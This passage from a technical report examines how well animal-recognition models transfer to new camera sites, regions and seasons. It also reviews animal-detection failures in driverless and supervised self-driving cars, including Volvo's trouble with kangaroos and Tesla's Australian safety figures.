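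The crops came from an early version of MegaDetector, the general detector that Beery and colleagues released in 2019. It missed some animals, mostly those with only a leg or tail in view, and Norman and colleagues left these out of the main comparison. Counting them as errors reduced the crop-based network's accuracy by 5%. A network trained on crops also did much worse on whole images, so a project that trains on crops must also run the detector on every new image.

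Errors like these can distort an ecological survey. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the pigs in intact forest but only 50% in logged forest. If pigs pass the cameras equally often in both, the survey will show 38% fewer pigs in the logged forest, and a reader could easily attribute the difference to logging.

### A newer model at 546 cameras

All the classifiers above trained on images from at most a few hundred cameras. A foundation model trained on a wide range of biological images might depend less on any one site. Jeon and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with StreamTrap, a benchmark of 546 cameras from 17 public datasets. The cameras are on several continents, but the benchmark scores each one separately.

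Jeon and colleagues used BioCLIP 2, which can name more than 800,000 species and, like CLIP, chooses the name that best matches the picture. They gave it images cropped to the animals and a list of the species that occur at each camera. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each species so that common animals don't dominate the result.

BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% zero-shot, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at 162. A broad foundation model thus works very well at many sites it hasn't trained on, but a user can't assume that a given site will be one of them. Jeon and colleagues had only moderate success using the model's confidence to predict which sites it would do well at.

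Some of this spread may arise because images from some cameras are harder to classify. Telling deer from porcupines is easier than telling apart six kinds of small cat, and some cameras take blurred or badly exposed pictures. Jeon and colleagues didn't test which features BioCLIP 2 used.

The list of local species greatly improved accuracy. On ten randomly chosen cameras, BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy was 82.5% with the list and 37.8% when the options were all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. The list works like SpeciesNet's country filter, but for a single camera. Someone has to know the local animals to write it, and it will leave out any species that has newly arrived or that nobody knew was there.

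### How a fixed site changes over time

If a model does badly at a camera, a user can label some pictures from that camera and train on them, which makes it a seen site. But the model must also work on next month's pictures, and the site will have changed by then. Grass grows and dies back, snow covers the ground, the light shifts with the season, and animals migrate. Beery and colleagues alternated their training and test days to avoid such differences between the two sets.

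Jeon and colleagues measured how much the species mix at a camera changed by adding up the size of the change in each species' share from one roughly monthly period to the next, then averaging over the periods. If deer fall from 80% of the pictures to 30% while coyotes rise from 20% to 70%, the measure is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is 0 when nothing changes and 2 when new species completely replace the old ones. Their two example cameras score 0.12 and 0.77.

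Some species also appear very rarely. The two most common classes at a camera averaged about 4,500 images, and the two least common averaged about 49. A model trained on July's pictures may therefore have almost no examples of an animal that is common in December.

### Adapting a model to one camera

To imitate real use, Jeon and colleagues trained BioCLIP 2 on all labelled pictures up to a given period and tested it on pictures from the next period. They ran this test on 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot scores.

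| Model | Average balanced accuracy at the 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on past periods | 53.2% |
| Recommended recipe on past periods | 82.2% |
| Recommended recipe on labelled pictures from every period | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because fine-tuning teaches the model how common each species is at the camera, but the test sets contain equal numbers of each species, so relying on those frequencies lowers accuracy. The loss might be smaller for a user who wants the most correct labels overall.

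The recipe has two parts. One is a training rule called balanced softmax. A classifier normally gives each species a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With s_c for the score of species c and n_c for its number of training images, balanced softmax calculates the probability during training as

P(c) = n_c exp(s_c) / Σ n_k exp(s_k),

where the sum runs over all the species k. Suppose a camera has 900 training images of deer and 100 of foxes, and a blurred picture fits both equally well. The formula gives deer a probability of 90% even though the two scores are equal. Training therefore has no need to raise the score for deer just because deer are common. When the model is in use, the counts are left out and it gives each species 50%. In terms of the equation for bobcats and coyotes at the start, the rule separates how common a species is from how well the picture fits it. It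 does nothing about a background that appears with one species more than another.

The other part is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small addition to some of them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, the addition is the product of a 1,000-by-8 table and an 8-by-1,000 table, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This preserves more of what the model learned from its original, much broader training data.

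Neither balanced softmax nor LoRA helped much alone. When models trained on pictures from every period, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%.

On past data, the recipe beat zero-shot BioCLIP 2 at 15 of the 20 cameras. The gains were largest where zero-shot scores were low. Scores rose by 5.6 to 26.8 points at all eight cameras with zero-shot scores below 73%. They fell by 1.0 to 6.7 points at five cameras, all with zero-shot scores above 73%.

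The recipe scored 8.2 points higher when the model trained on pictures from every period. Changes at the site probably explain much of this difference, though that model also had more pictures to learn from. Even then, the recipe did worse than the zero-shot model at 72 of the 546 cameras. At the six cameras with the largest losses, the training and test pictures differed sharply. For example, one set was mostly from daytime and the other mostly from night.

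Jeon and colleagues also looked for ways to recover the loss on future periods. On 50 further cameras, the recipe scored 79.8% when trained on past data and 87.0% when trained on data from every period. Choosing the best of the earlier models for each new period raised the 79.8% to 86.1%. A model from last winter may suit this winter better than one also trained on the latest autumn pictures. But the researchers chose each model by its score on the test pictures. The best of many scores will be high partly by luck, so 86.1% is an upper limit.

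More labelled pictures from the same camera don't always help. In a separate test on 80 cameras, Jeon and colleagues compared updating the model after a given period with leaving it unchanged, and measured accuracy on the next period. Updating raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 89.6% in the cases where it helped, and lowered it from 86.2% to 65.3% in the cases where it hurt.

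## Camera-trap tests in other regions and countries

When a model is used in another country, the pictures may show animals it has no labels for, and some of its labels may be for animals that don't live there. Beery and colleagues warned in 2019 that accuracy sometimes falls "catastrophically" in a new region, and blamed both changed backgrounds and unfamiliar species. Unfamiliar species can sharply lower a score even when no regional cue has failed, and most tests across regions don't separate the two causes.

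### When the label lists don't match

An ordinary classifier can't identify a species that isn't on its list. *Is conservation AI ready?*, which examines automated identification in Colombia, notes that the animal may get the most similar label on the list unless the software can also answer "unknown". If 30% of the pictures in a new region show unlisted species and the model still identifies 90% of the others correctly, its accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, even though its cues are as reliable as before.

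Labels for animals that don't live in the new region cause a different problem, because choosing one is always a mistake. In a forest without fallow deer, for example, a classifier might give a blurred roe deer a 45% chance of being a fallow deer and a 40% chance of being a roe deer. Deleting the fallow deer label would correct the error.

Tabak and colleagues tested their network in Canada on animals it had already been trained on, so no labels were missing. *Machine learning to classify animal species in camera trap images* (2019) reports 98% accuracy in the United States and 82% in Canada. The change of country alone may not explain the difference, because the Canadian images showed only four of the 27 kinds of animal in the training set (moose, cattle, elk and wild pigs), according to Research & Development World. In Tanzania, where the animals were new to the network, the researchers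 tested only whether it could tell that a picture contained an animal. It did so for 94% of the pictures with animals.

In a larger follow-up, *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 3 million images of 58 species from ten states. The network was 91% accurate on Canadian images, but its accuracy ranged from 36% to 91% across datasets from outside the training projects.

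### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report a much larger drop. They started with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, and trained a small layer, called an adapter, on top of its fixed image features, using cropped images of animals from the Serengeti. The resulting model correctly classified 84.77% of other Serengeti images but only 16.17% of images from the American Southwest sites that Beery and colleagues had used as unseen sites.

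The Serengeti data have 46 classes and the American data have 16. A user can switch CLIP from one set to the other by replacing the African animal names with American ones, so the correct name was always among the options. But the adapter was trained only to tell African animals apart. The features that separate a zebra from a wildebeest may be of little use for separating a bobcat from a coyote, and training on the African animals may have damaged CLIP's ability to distinguish the American ones. That could happen even if the adapter used no background information. The cameras, lighting and vegetation also changed, so the 69-point drop combines several effects.

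Santamaria and colleagues tested other versions of CLIP on the same American images, which helps to narrow down the cause.

| Model | Camera-trap training | Accuracy on the American images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with adapter | Other sites in the American Southwest | 69.10% |
| CLIP alone | None | 34.67% |
| CLIP with adapter | Serengeti | 16.17% |

CLIP alone is the fairer comparison for the Serengeti model, because both were tested on the same American pictures with the same list of names. Training in the Serengeti lowered accuracy on those pictures by 18.5 points. The other 50 points are the difference between a trained model on African images and an untrained one on American images, so they are weak evidence of what the adapter learned. The American images aren't too difficult for this design, since an adapter trained on nearby sites identified 69.10% of them correctly.

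Even the 18.5 points could come from African backgrounds that misled the adapter or from damage to features that distinguish American animals. Scoring only the animals on both lists or swapping the backgrounds would help separate these explanations.

The same experiment is also relevant to the gap that Beery and colleagues found between seen and unseen sites. CLIP alone had not trained on either group of sites, but it was right on 39.14% of the pictures from their seen sites and 34.67% of those from their unseen sites. The adapter trained on American images was right on 79.45% at the seen sites and 69.10% at the unseen ones. Part of that 10-point gap may therefore exist because the pictures from the unseen sites are harder for any model.

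### Adding descriptions in words

Santamaria and colleagues built WildIng, a system that adds written descriptions of animals to make recognition less dependent on region. A badger has a white stripe on its head wherever it lives, so a description of it should apply in any country.

The system uses text in two places. Before training, ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each species. A text encoder turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system averages these into one vector t for the species. When a picture arrives, a vision-language model called LLaVA describes the animal in words. The same encoder and a small trained network turn that description into a vector l, while CLIP's image encoder turns the picture itself into a vector v. The score for species j is

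S_j = α cos(v, t_j) + (1 − α) cos(l, t_j),

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Santamaria and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the picture and its description count equally. Suppose the picture matches raccoon at 0.32 and badger at 0.30, while LLaVA's description mentions the stripe and matches raccoon at 0.30 and badger at 0.40. The averages are 0.31 and 0.35, and the system answers "badger".

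None of the systems in the next table was trained on the American images. Long-CLIP is a version of CLIP that accepts longer texts, and WildIng is built on it. WildCLIP-LwF is CLIP fine-tuned on Serengeti images with a rule meant to preserve CLIP's earlier abilities.

| System | Beery's seen sites | Beery's unseen sites |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.14% | 34.67% |
| Long-CLIP | 42.41% | 37.55% |
| WildCLIP-LwF | 43.67% | 40.17% |
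| WildIng | 50.06% | 39.96% |

At the unseen sites, WildIng is 5.3 points better than CLIP, but 2.9 of those points come from replacing CLIP with Long-CLIP. The remaining 2.4 points are only slightly more than the typical variation between training runs, which was 1.9 points. WildCLIP-LwF does as well at the unseen sites without any descriptions. At the other sites, WildIng's gain over Long-CLIP is much larger, at 7.7 points.

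Santamaria and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributes. With no training, replacing standard phrases such as "a camera trap image of a badger" with ChatGPT's descriptions raised accuracy from 37.18% to 39.11% at the unseen sites but lowered it from 46.67% to 40.32% at the other sites. When the image vector was removed from the full system, accuracy at the unseen sites was only 26.66%, so the text can't replace the picture.

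The gain also depends heavily on which model writes the descriptions. With text from three other language models, WildIng scored between 20% and 23% at the unseen sites, well below Long-CLIP alone. LLaVA's descriptions can also be wrong. It described one animal as a horse when the picture showed something else, and it produced vague or unrelated text for blurred pictures.

Labelled pictures from the new region helped far more than descriptions. When WildIng was trained on other American sites, it scored 75.80% at the unseen sites, and WildCLIP scored 84.47%.

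### Two ways to score the same British images

Fergus scored every model twice to deal with mismatched labels. DeepFaune-UK is a version of the DeepFaune classifier with its European classes replaced by 28 British ones. Fergus fine-tuned it on 42,719 crops and tested it on 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project. The test set covered 14 species and included 2,857 empty images.

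Under the exact score, an answer is correct only if it names the species. Under the matched score, it only has to be as precise as DeepFaune's own list allows, so "squirrel" is correct for a grey squirrel and "lagomorph" for a rabbit. Under both scores, reporting no animal is correct for an empty picture. Fergus also made a second British model, version 1.3, by fine-tuning the newest release of DeepFaune in the same way.

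| Model | Exact species | Matched labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK 1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune-UK 1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

DeepFaune ranks last on the exact-species score and first on the matched score, although its answers are the same in both. It has no exact label for eight of the 14 species, including rabbits, pheasants and both squirrels. Those eight appear in about 39% of the images, so DeepFaune could have scored at most about 61% on exact species. Its cues mostly still work in Britain, based on the matched score, which is the relevant one for that question. A survey of red squirrels would need the exact score.

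SpeciesNet has labels for both squirrels and for the British birds, but it often returns a broader label when its confidence is low. It labelled 2,609 images "rabbit and hare family", which the matched score counts as correct for a rabbit. It labelled another 2,264 "deer family", which the matched score counts as wrong because DeepFaune distinguishes several kinds of deer.

DeepFaune's lead of 2.6 points over the first British model may not hold at other sites. Pictures from the same contributor tend to look alike, so Fergus repeatedly resampled the test set by whole contributors, which gave a 95% range of −0.2 to 4.6 points for the lead. On 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap with the training data, the British model scored 90.5% and DeepFaune 89.9%. Fine-tuning therefore supplied the names that British users need, but it did not clearly improve recognition of the animals.

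### Roe deer, empty frames and extra training images

More than half of DeepFaune-UK 1.2's errors were of two kinds. It labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, although the test images contained no fallow deer, and it labelled 848 of the 2,857 empty frames as containing an animal.

Fergus attributes the deer mistakes to the longer British list, which gives the model more ways to be wrong. That can't be the full explanation, because DeepFaune also has a label for fallow deer and made the same mistake only six times. The species mix in training may have contributed, because Fergus sampled the training images so that rare species appeared about as often as common ones. This would make the model predict fallow deer too often at sites with many roe deer and no fallow deer.

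The starting model also affected the errors. Version 1.3 had a different starting model from version 1.2 but used the same training crops and sampling. It mislabelled 126 roe deer as fallow deer, down from 407, but mislabelled 203 as muntjac, up from 42, so the two errors together fell only from 449 to 329. Fergus didn't test whether the backgrounds played a part.

The test also showed that a good score at familiar sites can be a poor guide to how a model handles a rare species. DeepFaune-UK told red and grey squirrels apart almost perfectly on held-out crops from its training sites. The MammalWeb images included only three of a red squirrel, all from one sequence, and both versions labelled all three as grey squirrels. Three images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake would matter if the model controlled a trap for grey squirrels.

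To find out how much data the model needed, Fergus retrained it on random subsets of the training crops, three times for each size. Macro-F1 on the British test images averaged 0.838 with 4,270 crops, a tenth of the total, and 0.839 with all 42,719. Fergus concludes that most of the model's ability to work at new sites comes from pretraining, and that extra labelling should go into new sites and easily confused species. Because the subsets were random, a tenth of the crops probably still covered many of the sites. The test shows that ten times as many pictures of the same sites added almost nothing, but it didn't measure how well the model would do if trained on a tenth of the sites.

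On held-out crops from familiar data, the model trained on everything scored 0.993. Only part of the fall to 0.839 on the British test can be due to the new sites, because part comes from the scoring. The model missed all three pictures of muntjac, one of the 14 species, which lowered macro-F1 by about six points. The released version 1.2 scored 0.850 overall, but averaged 0.908 over the 12 species with more than three pictures. The British test also counted the detector's mistakes, whereas the familiar test gave the classifier crops that were known to contain animals.

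### Keeping regional knowledge outside the model

A developer can also supply a list of local species instead of relying on the classifier to learn which species live where. Google's *SpeciesNet* does this by country, according to its documentation. The classifier first ranks the species without knowing where the picture was taken. If the user has entered a country code and the top-ranked species doesn't live in that country, the software replaces it with a broader group that does. Without the code, SpeciesNet might report a kangaroo in England.

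Anyone can read and edit a country's species list without retraining the model, and one classifier can serve every country. In the British test, DeepFaune labelled one animal a raccoon and another a chamois. Neither species lives in Britain, so a country filter would have caught both mistakes. But SpeciesNet's filter replaces a species it rules out with a less specific label, not with the next species in the ranking, so it makes the output more reliable without necessarily identifying more animals.

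Like the single-camera lists that Jeon and colleagues used, the filter leaves out new arrivals. If a kangaroo escaped from a zoo in England and SpeciesNet recognised it, the filter would hide the correct answer. A list drawn up before grey squirrels and muntjac were introduced to Britain would have blocked both species. Wildlife agencies may want to hear about new arrivals more than any other sightings. SpeciesNet saves the classifier's top five answers from before the filter, so a user can search them for new arrivals.

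A national list wouldn't have prevented the fallow deer mistakes, because fallow deer live in parts of Britain. SpeciesNet can filter by state in the United States, but only by country elsewhere.

A filter cannot make a classifier recognise a species it was not trained on. Birch and Morris (2026), in *Where wild things roam*, describe how the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version of SpeciesNet to recognise animals missing from the original, such as the musky rat-kangaroo.

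*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports a test of SpeciesNet on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi with the country filter on. The results can be compared with Google's figures for SpeciesNet.

| | Google's held-out projects | Three African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Gave a species name | 83% | 57% |
| Species name correct when given | 94.5% | 93.6% |

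SpeciesNet named a species much less often in Africa than in Google's own test, but it was nearly as reliable when it did. It named the right species in 53.0% of the African images. In another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo, and in 7.8% it gave a broader label that was wrong, such as the deer family for an antelope. In the images from the Malawian woodland, it named the right species only 34.2% of the time.

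DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier fine-tuned on 52,292 images from sub-Saharan Africa, correctly classified 90.1% of the same test images. Its accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland, at between 89% and 92%, although none of its training images came from the test projects. The comparison with SpeciesNet favours DeepFaune-SSA, however, because the test included only animals on its list of 33. SpeciesNet had to choose from more than 2,000 labels, and the scoring counted every broader answer as wrong.

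### Finding animals and naming them

MegaDetector avoids the problem of mismatched species lists because it labels every species "animal". In an evaluation by Vélez and colleagues, cited in *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), its F1 score ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 on different users' data.

The African test shows the benefit of a broadly trained detector. DeepFaune-SSA finds animals with MegaDetector, which missed them in only 1.6% of images. Two other models were trained on the same regional images to find and name animals in one step. They found nothing in about a quarter of the images, and when they found an animal, they named it correctly only 72% of the time. In Britain, Fergus found that MegaDetector located about 97% of the animals, compared with 84% for a detector fine-tuned on local images. That test may have favoured MegaDetector, because an earlier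 version of it drew most of the reference boxes, which people then checked.

These figures measure how many animals the detector finds, but it was less successful at ignoring empty scenes. DeepFaune-UK reported an animal in 848 British frames labelled empty, in each case because the detector had marked something as an animal. Version 1.3, which has a different classifier but the same detector, reported animals in the same 848 frames. Some of the labels were wrong, since at least five of a random sample of 48 of these frames did contain an animal. Raising the detector's confidence threshold reduced the false alarms but made it miss more real animals. The African test couldn't measure false alarms in empty scenes, because it used only pictures labelled with an animal.

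Released species models tend to perform worse on users' own pictures than they did for their developers. Vélez and colleagues tested several platforms on users' data and found low to moderate recall for most species, so most users would still have to check the results. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues also describe two independent evaluations of an earlier British model. Its identifications of foxes and hedgehogs were usually right, but it missed too many animals until it was retrained, and it remained less accurate than human experts. Results were better in Gabon, where Whytock and colleagues tested a model at 227 camera stations that had supplied no training images. The model labelled 90% of 23,868 pictures correctly, even though some showed species that were not in its training data.

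### Three regions of Japan

Comparing regions within one country makes it easier to keep the species list the same. In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped images from farmland and forest in Mie, Shizuoka and Wakayama. About three-quarters were infrared pictures taken at night. The researchers trained models on two regions and tested them on the third, using five common species: sika deer, raccoon dog, wild boar, macaque and hare.

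| Model | Tested on Mie | Tested on Shizuoka | Tested on Wakayama |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, fixed features | 83.9% | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1% | 93.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet network, fine-tuned | 88.4% | 95.7% | 72.5% |
| DINOv2, fixed features | 97.5% | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Every model did worst in Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 points below its average in the other two regions. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and not in any one model. The choice of model still makes a large difference: DINOv2, which learned general image features without labels, made half as many errors in Wakayama as BioCLIP did with fixed features.

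Camera type may be part of the reason, because Mie supplied photographs and the other two regions supplied video, but it can't be the main one. When the researchers trained on one video region and tested on the other, BioCLIP's fixed features gave 83.6% in Shizuoka and 53.1% in Wakayama.

Two results count against another possible explanation, that Wakayama's pictures are simply harder. Experts agreed on the labels about as often there as in Shizuoka. The fine-tuned ImageNet network also did better when it was trained on some Wakayama camera positions and tested on another. It scored between 78% and 98% at the seven positions, compared with 72.5% after training on the other two regions. The pictures therefore contain enough information to name most of the animals, and training on nearby cameras helps a network use it. BioCLIP's fixed features did not benefit as consistently, scoring between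 47% and 76%.

The species mix is harder to rule out as an explanation. Raccoon dogs are the most common animal in Mie, sika deer and macaques in Shizuoka, and sika deer and wild boar in Wakayama. In the Wakayama test, the model with BioCLIP features misclassified some hares, boar and raccoon dogs as sika deer with 97 to 99% confidence. It may have put too high a prior probability on deer, or it may have relied on something in the scenes that appeared alongside deer in the training regions. Inoshita and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

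Methods that aim for equal performance across groups didn't solve the problem. Group DRO reduced the gap in macro-F1 between Wakayama and the other regions from 0.143 to 0.085, but mainly because the score in Mie fell from 0.536 to 0.430. Wakayama's score rose only from 0.371 to 0.375.

Inoshita and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence could be used to detect animals that weren't on its list of species. They measured how often confidence was lower for an unlisted animal than for a listed one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 96% in Mie, 84% in Shizuoka and 66% in Wakayama, where the model was also worst at identifying listed species.

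Confidence was still useful for deciding which pictures people should check. Keeping only the most confident half of the Wakayama answers raised accuracy from 59.3% to 81.5%. The same rule gave 98.7% accuracy in Mie, so a confidence threshold that works well in one region can accept many more wrong answers in another.

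## Reported animal-detection failures in vehicles

Researchers can't rerun a car's encounter with a kangaroo the way they can retrain a camera-trap model on different sites to see what changes. The public account of such an encounter is often a sentence or two from the manufacturer. Retellings of the Volvo case have also changed its details, so it's best to start from the earliest sources.

### From moose to kangaroos

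Volvo designed its animal detection for Swedish roads, where cars hit about 20 moose a day, according to the World Economic Forum. The company knew from the start that the system wouldn't cover Australia. Before it went on sale, Volvo's safety engineer Martin Magnusson told reporters the first version would focus on large animals such as moose and cows, which cause the worst injuries. CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection* reports that the first version wouldn't help drivers avoid kangaroos, and that Volvo planned to test later versions in Australia.

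In October 2015 a team from Volvo Cars went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. In its announcement, the company described kangaroos as smaller and more erratic than the moose, reindeer and cows it had studied in Sweden. The planned system would use a radar in the grille to detect moving objects and a camera in the windscreen to work out which way they were going.

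The announcement gives the computer's reaction time as 0.05 seconds, against about 1.2 seconds for a person. At 100 km/h, the car would therefore travel 32 m less before braking. But if it measured a kangaroo's distance incorrectly during a 0.8-second hop and did not brake until the animal landed, it would travel 22 m during the hop and lose most of that advantage.

The distance problem became public in June 2017, when David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told ABC News (2017) that when a kangaroo is "in the air it actually looks like it's further away", and that it looks closer when it lands. The reporter explained, in their own words, that the cars use the ground as a reference point, though later articles attribute this explanation to Pickett.

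Pickett also said that the system first has to recognise the animal, which is hard because a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands or moves. Most retellings leave out this second problem.

A year before the interview, Pickett gave evidence to the NSW Parliament's *Inquiry into Driverless Vehicles and Road Safety in New South Wales* (2016). The filming at Tidbinbilla had taken place eight months earlier, but Pickett didn't mention kangaroos or any other animal. When a committee member asked about the biggest risks of Volvo's planned trial in Sweden, Pickett talked mainly about educating people and the risk of distracting other drivers.

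The omission doesn't show that Volvo was unaware of the problem. The hearing was mostly about motorways, and no one asked Pickett about animals. The cars planned for the Swedish trial would also have all-round radar and a laser, which measure distance without using the ground.

### What caused Volvo's error

The error Pickett described is in the direction the ground-contact formula predicts, since raised feet make an animal seem farther away than it is. Poor visibility is a less likely cause, because it wouldn't come and go with each hop. A driving decision can't explain it, because the error was in the distance estimate itself.

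Apparent size could also produce this pattern. Suppose the software assumes that a kangaroo is 1.5 m tall, but its outline is only 1 m tall in mid-hop. The software would estimate that a kangaroo 30 m away was 45 m away, and the estimate would drop again when the animal landed and straightened up. Pickett's remark about changing shapes makes this plausible. Both explanations involve a regional cue, because a walking moose keeps some feet on the ground and stays about the same height.

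The recognition problem may not involve a regional cue at all, since the system might never have trained on a sitting kangaroo.

Neither explanation of the distance error easily accounts for the radar, because a hop shouldn't have affected its measurement. The system may have needed the camera and radar to agree before it accepted an object, or Volvo's engineers may have noticed the error while running the camera software alone on their film, but the published accounts don't settle the question.

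They also give no error rate, number of kangaroos tested or distances, and they don't specify whether programmers wrote the ground rule or a network learned it from data. That would affect the repair, because a programmer could switch off a written rule for animals, but correcting a learned one would probably require new training data.

Without such details, small changes in wording can change the apparent cause of a failure. FleetOwner's *Kangaroos, road chaos challenge driverless technology* (2017) reports that a landing kangaroo seems closer than it really is, but Pickett told ABC only that it looks closer than it did in the air. On flat ground, the formula gives the correct distance when the kangaroo lands, so an underestimate at that moment would suggest a different fault.

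Pickett told ABC that the problem wouldn't delay driverless cars in Australia, but that Volvo had to solve it before introducing them. According to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, Volvo was using the Tidbinbilla data to build a system to detect kangaroos and brake for them. It isn't clear how well that system worked.

### Tesla's first year in Australia

Tesla launched Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Australia and New Zealand in September 2025. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Within two weeks owners had driven a million kilometres with it, according to The Driven (2025), and one Tesla had used it to travel more than 13,500 km around Australia.

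The system is relevant to the kangaroo problem because it relies on cameras to observe the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety filing for European approval, lists eight cameras and mentions no radar or lidar. Without either, the system would have no direct measurement to correct an error in judging distance from images. It is unknown whether the software uses ground contact to judge distance.

*特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (IT之家, 2026) reports the figures Tesla published for FSD's first year in Australia and New Zealand, to 16 September 2026. They compare 160 million km driven with FSD to 2.4 billion km driven manually in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on.

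| Event | With the system | Manual driving | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, major or minor | Every 1.78 million km | Every 1.07 million km | 40% |
| Automatic emergency braking | Every 17,432 km | Every 5,989 km | 66% |
| Hard braking | Every 1,823 km | Every 180 km | 90% |

These rates imply about 90 collisions with the system and 2,240 without it. With only 90 collisions, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 26% to 51%, accounting only for chance. This is still good evidence that collisions were less frequent with the system on, but we can learn little from it about animals.

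If one in ten collisions under manual driving involved an animal, 15 of the 150 collisions expected over 160 million km at the manual rate would be with animals. The 90 collisions with the system in use could include very different numbers of animal collisions.

| Collisions in 160 million km | At the manual rate | With the system, if it handles animals well | With the system, if it handles animals badly |
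|---|---|---|---|
| With animals | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| All others | 135 | 85 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 90 |

In the last column, the system hits animals twice as often as manual drivers do, but the total still falls by 40%. The reported figures fit either column.

Fewer emergency stops don't show that a car is detecting kangaroos better either. The car may be detecting them early and slowing down gently, or it may be failing to detect them at all.

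### Where and when people use the system

The 40% reduction could also come partly from the choice of roads. Suppose that, with or without the system, cars have 0.4 collisions per million km on highways and 1.5 on other roads. If 51% of manual driving and 85% of driving with the system took place on highways, the overall collision rates would be almost exactly the ones Tesla reported.

The reported figures don't give the actual shares of highway and non-highway driving in Australia. These shares can change quickly. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the share of the system's miles driven off highways in the United States rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. Tesla can separate the two types of driving, as its first European figures gave collisions by road type, according to zecar.

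Time of day also matters for kangaroos, which are most active around sunrise and sunset. If drivers tend to switch the system off on country roads at dusk, cars using it will encounter few kangaroos and hit few, however badly it detects them. Tesla acknowledges the general problem in its European filing, saying that its fleet data don't control for lighting, weather or traffic. It describes its comparisons as associations, not estimates of the system's effects.

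Some failures also go unrecorded because the driver intervenes. If the car doesn't react to a kangaroo but the driver brakes in time, no collision enters the data, so the figures measure the system and its driver together.

The reported reduction in collisions depends heavily on the comparison group. In the North American data in Tesla's filing, major collisions were 40–69% less frequent with the system than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. They were 71–90% less frequent than in manually driven Teslas without those features. Tesla advertises seven times fewer collisions on its Australian page for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, but the local figures show only about 1.7 times fewer.

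The cars may differ as well. According to IT之家, the system launched in Australia only on Teslas with the newer hardware. The manual kilometres may therefore include many older cars. Tesla also released a new version of the software there in mid-2026, so the year's total combines versions that may handle animals differently.

### A hundred days in Queensland

Road tests by independent researchers can record driver interventions that collision totals leave out. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes a test in which Zheng and colleagues at the University of Queensland used a Tesla Model Y with its self-driving system every day for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the car showed an important limitation, and they never completed a trip without intervening.

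The car often failed in ordinary situations. It weaved almost every time it approached one small bridge, and the researchers had to intervene at more than 90% of time-restricted speed limits, such as those in school zones. It also mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. Zheng mentions no encounter with an animal in the account.

That isn't evidence that the car handles animals well. If animals account for one in ten collisions in manual driving, as in the example above, a driver would hit an animal about every 11 million km, or once in 800 trips around Australia. A test car could have to brake for kangaroos far more often than that, but Zheng doesn't report how often it did.

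The failure at the bridge is easier to explain because it happened nearly every time. A tester could return at another hour, repaint the markings or approach from the other side, and see whether the car still weaved. A kangaroo seldom crosses the same road twice in the same way, so researchers need the sensor recording from the original encounter.

Australia has not yet settled its rules for supervised self-driving systems. The Conversation's *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here* notes that the European Union requires manufacturers to keep data from critical safety systems and share it for crash investigations. A similar rule in Australia could give investigators the recordings they need after a serious collision with a kangaroo, though near misses might still go unexamined.

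### Pets killed in San Francisco

The best-known American cases involve Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Guzman (2023) reports that one of its cars killed a small dog in San Francisco. In a later case, Waymo acknowledged that one of its taxis had run over a cat that lived in a San Francisco shop, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wades Into the Debate Over Robotaxis Killing Cats*.

A regional cue probably didn't cause either death. Dogs and cats live in every city where Waymo might have collected training data, and they look much the same everywhere. They also walk on the ground, so they wouldn't normally cause the error that a hopping kangaroo can.

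The Independent reports that someone complained to the city after the cat's death, saying Waymo's cars shouldn't be on the street if they couldn't spot small animals in the dark. The cat's size and position are more plausible explanations than darkness alone, because Waymo's cars carry lidar, which supplies its own light. A cat reflects few laser pulses at a distance, and once it is close to the wheels or under the car, the bodywork may hide it from the sensors.

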